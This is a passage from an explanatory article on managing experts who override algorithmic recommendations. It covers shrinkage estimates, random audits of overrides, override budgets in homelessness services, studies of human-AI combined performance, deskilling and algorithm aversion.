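A partial remedy for luck is to pull each expert's result toward the group average. If the group averages *g* and an expert's observed rate is *x*, the adjusted estimate is

*g* + *w*(*x* − *g*), where *w* = *v*/(*v* + *s*).

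Here *v* is the variance in skill between experts, and *s* is the variance that luck adds to each expert's record. When each expert has made 153 overrides and the average rate is 50%, luck alone would give the observed rates a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the actual standard deviation is 6.4 points, then *s* is about 16, *v* is about 6.4² − 16 = 25, and *w* is 25/41, or 0.61. An expert with an observed rate of 60% gets an adjusted estimate of 56%. If she had made only 30 overrides, *s* would be about 83 and her estimate would be 52%.

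If the 60 experts are equally skilled, their rates will vary by only about the 4 points that luck produces. Then *w* is close to zero, and the three lucky experts get almost the same estimate as everyone else.

An employer could skip the 5% test and license anyone whose adjusted estimate is above the break-even rate. In a group that averages 45%, with the same spread of skill, an expert with 153 overrides would need to be right in about 53% of them, and one with 30 in about 67%. This rule makes sense when refusing a good expert does about as much harm as licensing a bad one. The 5% test is stricter and suits decisions that are hard to reverse.

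### Canceling some overrides at random

All of these calculations require knowing whether each override was right. When the decision changes the outcome, an organization can use a random audit. Experts propose overrides as usual, but a computer cancels some of them at random and keeps the formula's recommendation. The difference in results between the canceled overrides and the ones allowed to stand measures what the overrides achieve, as in the first car-parts trial.

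Suppose results are good in 60% of cases where the override goes ahead and 40% of cases where the computer cancels it. An expert who is right in 60% of yes-or-no overrides produces the same gain, because the formula would be right in the other 40%. With the same error rates as before, the audit needs about 150 proposals if it cancels half of them and about 230 if it cancels one in five. Canceling fewer takes longer but blocks only about 46 overrides instead of 75.

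The computer should choose whether to cancel an override only after the expert has committed to it and recorded a reason. Experts must not be able to resubmit a canceled override. Otherwise the most determined experts will get every override through, and the audit will compare the overrides they care about with the ones they don't.

Random audits are easiest to defend when informed people could reasonably disagree about the override and a mistake would do modest, reversible harm. Canceling a merchant's decision to keep stocking a wiper blade meets both conditions. But it would be wrong to cancel an override when the expert knows a specific fact that makes the formula's recommendation dangerous. If a doctor reports that a patient is allergic to the recommended drug, the hospital should not give the patient the drug to test the doctor's judgment. A court might accept an audit that released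 some low-risk defendants whom a judge wanted to detain, but it could hardly accept one that jailed defendants whom the judge had decided to free.

An organization should therefore list the exemptions in advance and count how often experts claim them. If half of all proposals soon cite an exemption, the audit covers only the other half, and somebody should check whether the claims are true.

### A budget of overrides

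A limit on the number of overrides forces experts to decide when to use them. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out how to make that decision in a model of homelessness services. By default, a scarce place goes to the neediest household. A caseworker may instead give it to a household that would benefit more, but only a fixed number of times.

Suppose she has two cases left and one override. In each case, the gain from overriding is zero half the time and otherwise somewhere between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. An override that she doesn't use in the second case is worthless, so there she will use it for any gain at all. Before she sees that case, her expected gain from having the override is

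½ × 0 + ½ × 5 = 2.5.

If she uses the override on the first case, she gives up this 2.5, so she should use it only if the gain is above 2.5, which happens 37.5% of the time. This rule gains 3.9 on average, compared with 3.75 if she uses the override on the first gain of any size, so careful timing adds little here. With three cases left, the threshold rises to 3.9, the average gain from saving the override for the last two cases.

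With more cases and a larger budget, the threshold is the amount that one more override would add to the expected gains from the remaining cases. Pokharel and colleagues prove that multiplying all the gains by 100 doesn't change how often the caseworker should override, because the threshold also becomes 100 times as high. The shape of the distribution does change how often. Suppose the gain is zero in 50% of cases, 1 in 49% and 201 in 1%. The average is still 2.5, but now the caseworker should override only one first case in 100. If a rare override can prevent a disaster, experts should save their budget for it.

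Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from St. Louis for 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. Because there was no formula at the time, the researchers reconstructed the caseworkers' usual practice with a short decision tree based on 34 facts about each household, and counted any departure from it as an override. By this measure, caseworkers overrode the usual practice in 21.3% of cases. The figure was 23.4% with a tree two levels deep and 19.7% with one six levels deep.

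Caseworkers were less likely to deny transitional housing to someone the tree would have placed there when more households had recently left it. An increase of 4.4 households (one standard deviation) in the previous week's departures was associated with 19% lower odds of such a denial. The odds of an override in either direction were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. They also tended to be higher in October, when the federal fiscal year begins, than in later months.

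People with a limited budget of overrides might behave like this, but so might people who notice when beds are free. Monday's households may also differ from Thursday's, because some have waited all weekend. Pokharel and colleagues rightly treat the calendar patterns as descriptive. The St. Louis caseworkers didn't have a fixed number of overrides, and the records don't show what each override gained, so the data can't establish whether a budget would help.

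The model also assumes the caseworker sees the true gain before she decides, so she never makes a harmful override. A real caseworker has only an impression of who will benefit. Pokharel and colleagues suggest she could compare the threshold with the gain she should expect given what she knows, but they leave noisy information to future work. For now, the stronger argument for a budget is that it limits the damage from bad overrides. The budget would need an exception for malfunctions, because the Allegheny screeners could have used up a year's budget correcting false zeros.

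### Using the expert as a source of data

If experts keep overriding a formula for the same good reason, the organization should try adding that reason to the formula. For instance, a stocking tool could include a supplier's report of rising demand, so merchants no longer have to correct the tool's output by hand.

The override record alone can't show whether this will work, because experts write down a reason only when they override. In Oregon, for example, a list of the special strengths of applicants below Dawes's cut-off would have left out applicants above it who had similar strengths. To test a reason, experts need to record whether it applies in a random sample of all cases, including those where they follow the formula.

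Some knowledge is too varied to capture with a checkbox. A merchant may combine clues from a supplier's tone of voice, a rival's empty shelves and a rumor about a recall. The company can ask for her forecast and use it as an input to the formula. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, describes a version of this called "integrative judgment," in which the expert's information enters the statistical model as a variable and the model produces a new forecast.

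Flicker's method also calculates the order. As *Managerial Insight and “Optimal” Algorithms* explains, it uses a manager's past forecasts to convert her latest one into probabilities for different levels of demand. In a simplified example, a manager forecasts sales of 200 units. In the past, when she has forecast about 200, sales have averaged 170, with a standard deviation of 20. The shop loses $9 on each sale it misses and $1 on each unit left over, so it should order enough to meet demand with probability 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. If demand follows a bell curve, the order should be 170 + 1.28 × 20, or about 196 units.

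The manager's forecast was 30 units too high on average, but it still contained information about demand, and the calculation kept that information while removing the bias. She also didn't have to work out how much extra stock to hold, which the national retailer's forecasters got wrong. In four of Flicker's eight experiments, participants got their private information from images, colors and tones instead of numbers, and the method worked equally well.

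The correction works only if the manager's habits stay the same. Once she learns that the system turns her 200 into 170, she may start entering 230. The system will eventually adjust, but until then the shop will order too much. She should be less tempted to inflate her forecast if the company tells her it will judge her on that forecast's accuracy, not on the final order.

### Whether the person or the AI is better alone

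An organization with no override record can start by finding out whether its experts or its formula does better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

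The average combines two very different results. When the AI alone was better than the person alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations. When the person was better, the combination beat the person by 0.46. One experiment used the same setup for several tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. With photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

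These experiments suggest that experts who do worse than a formula overall usually don't limit their overrides to the cases in which they beat it. Restricting overrides is therefore most useful where the formula is clearly stronger, and may do harm where the expert is clearly stronger. Some of the shortfall is probably an artifact, though, because choosing the better of two scores after the experiment tends to favor the one that was raised by chance.

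Newer AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues now run a review of experiments on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers' own checks of this work were small, so the exact figures could change.

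Giving people and AI separate parts of a task was associated with better results in the new review. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance. Neither review can show that dividing the work caused the improvement, but both results are consistent with the argument for deferral, in which doctors and AI handle different scans.

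Another way to divide the work is to withhold some recommendations. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, had people make 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants, with advice from one of several algorithms. People did best with an algorithm designed for users who follow advice only when they are unsure. They did better than either unaided people or the best algorithm alone. A company may therefore be able to prevent some bad decisions by changing what its formula recommends, without forbidding overrides. However, the participants were not real managers.

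### What restrictions cost

Experts who seldom make their own decisions may lose the ability to do so, and then nobody will notice when the formula fails. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a way to measure this loss of skill. An organization randomly assigns some experts to work with the formula and others to work without it. It later takes the formula away from some of the first group and compares their decisions with those of experts who never had it. If the experts who lost the formula do worse, using it has reduced their skill.

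Most existing trials of algorithmic assistance don't examine how people's behavior changes as they keep using the algorithm. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials, and only 51 did. A simple precaution is to have experts decide a random sample of cases before they see the formula's answer. This keeps them in practice and shows how well they do alone.

Restrictions can also cause resentment. In the experiment by Goodwin and colleagues, participants resisted both the ban on small changes and the advice, and they found the advice less acceptable, which surprised the researchers. According to OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, people like adjusting forecasts partly because it makes the result feel like their own. Giving them another kind of choice may help. *Human judgment*, a chapter from another forecasting textbook, cites laboratory experiments in which people accepted software's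 forecasts more readily when they had chosen the statistical model themselves. If all the models have passed the same tests, letting people choose among them reduces accuracy only slightly.

Showing managers their own results may also reduce resistance. The special issue's introduction describes an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues in which managers could leave hiring decisions to an algorithm. The share who did so rose from 34% to 50% when they learned how well they themselves had done.

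The most serious risk is that people stop using the formula altogether. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants often chose the human even after seeing the algorithm do better.

The same researchers tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Participants earned money for accurate forecasts and could use their own or an imperfect algorithm's. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This held even when they could make only very small changes.

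The improvement came from getting people to use the algorithm, not from their changes to it. Suppose a formula misses by 10 units on average, people's own forecasts miss by 14, and small human changes raise the formula's error to 10.5. If 40% of staff refuse to use a formula they can't change, the average error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 14 = 11.6. If allowing small changes cuts refusals to 20%, the average error falls to 0.8 × 10.5 + 0.2 × 14 = 11.2. If the company can get everyone to use the unmodified formula, the average error is only 10.
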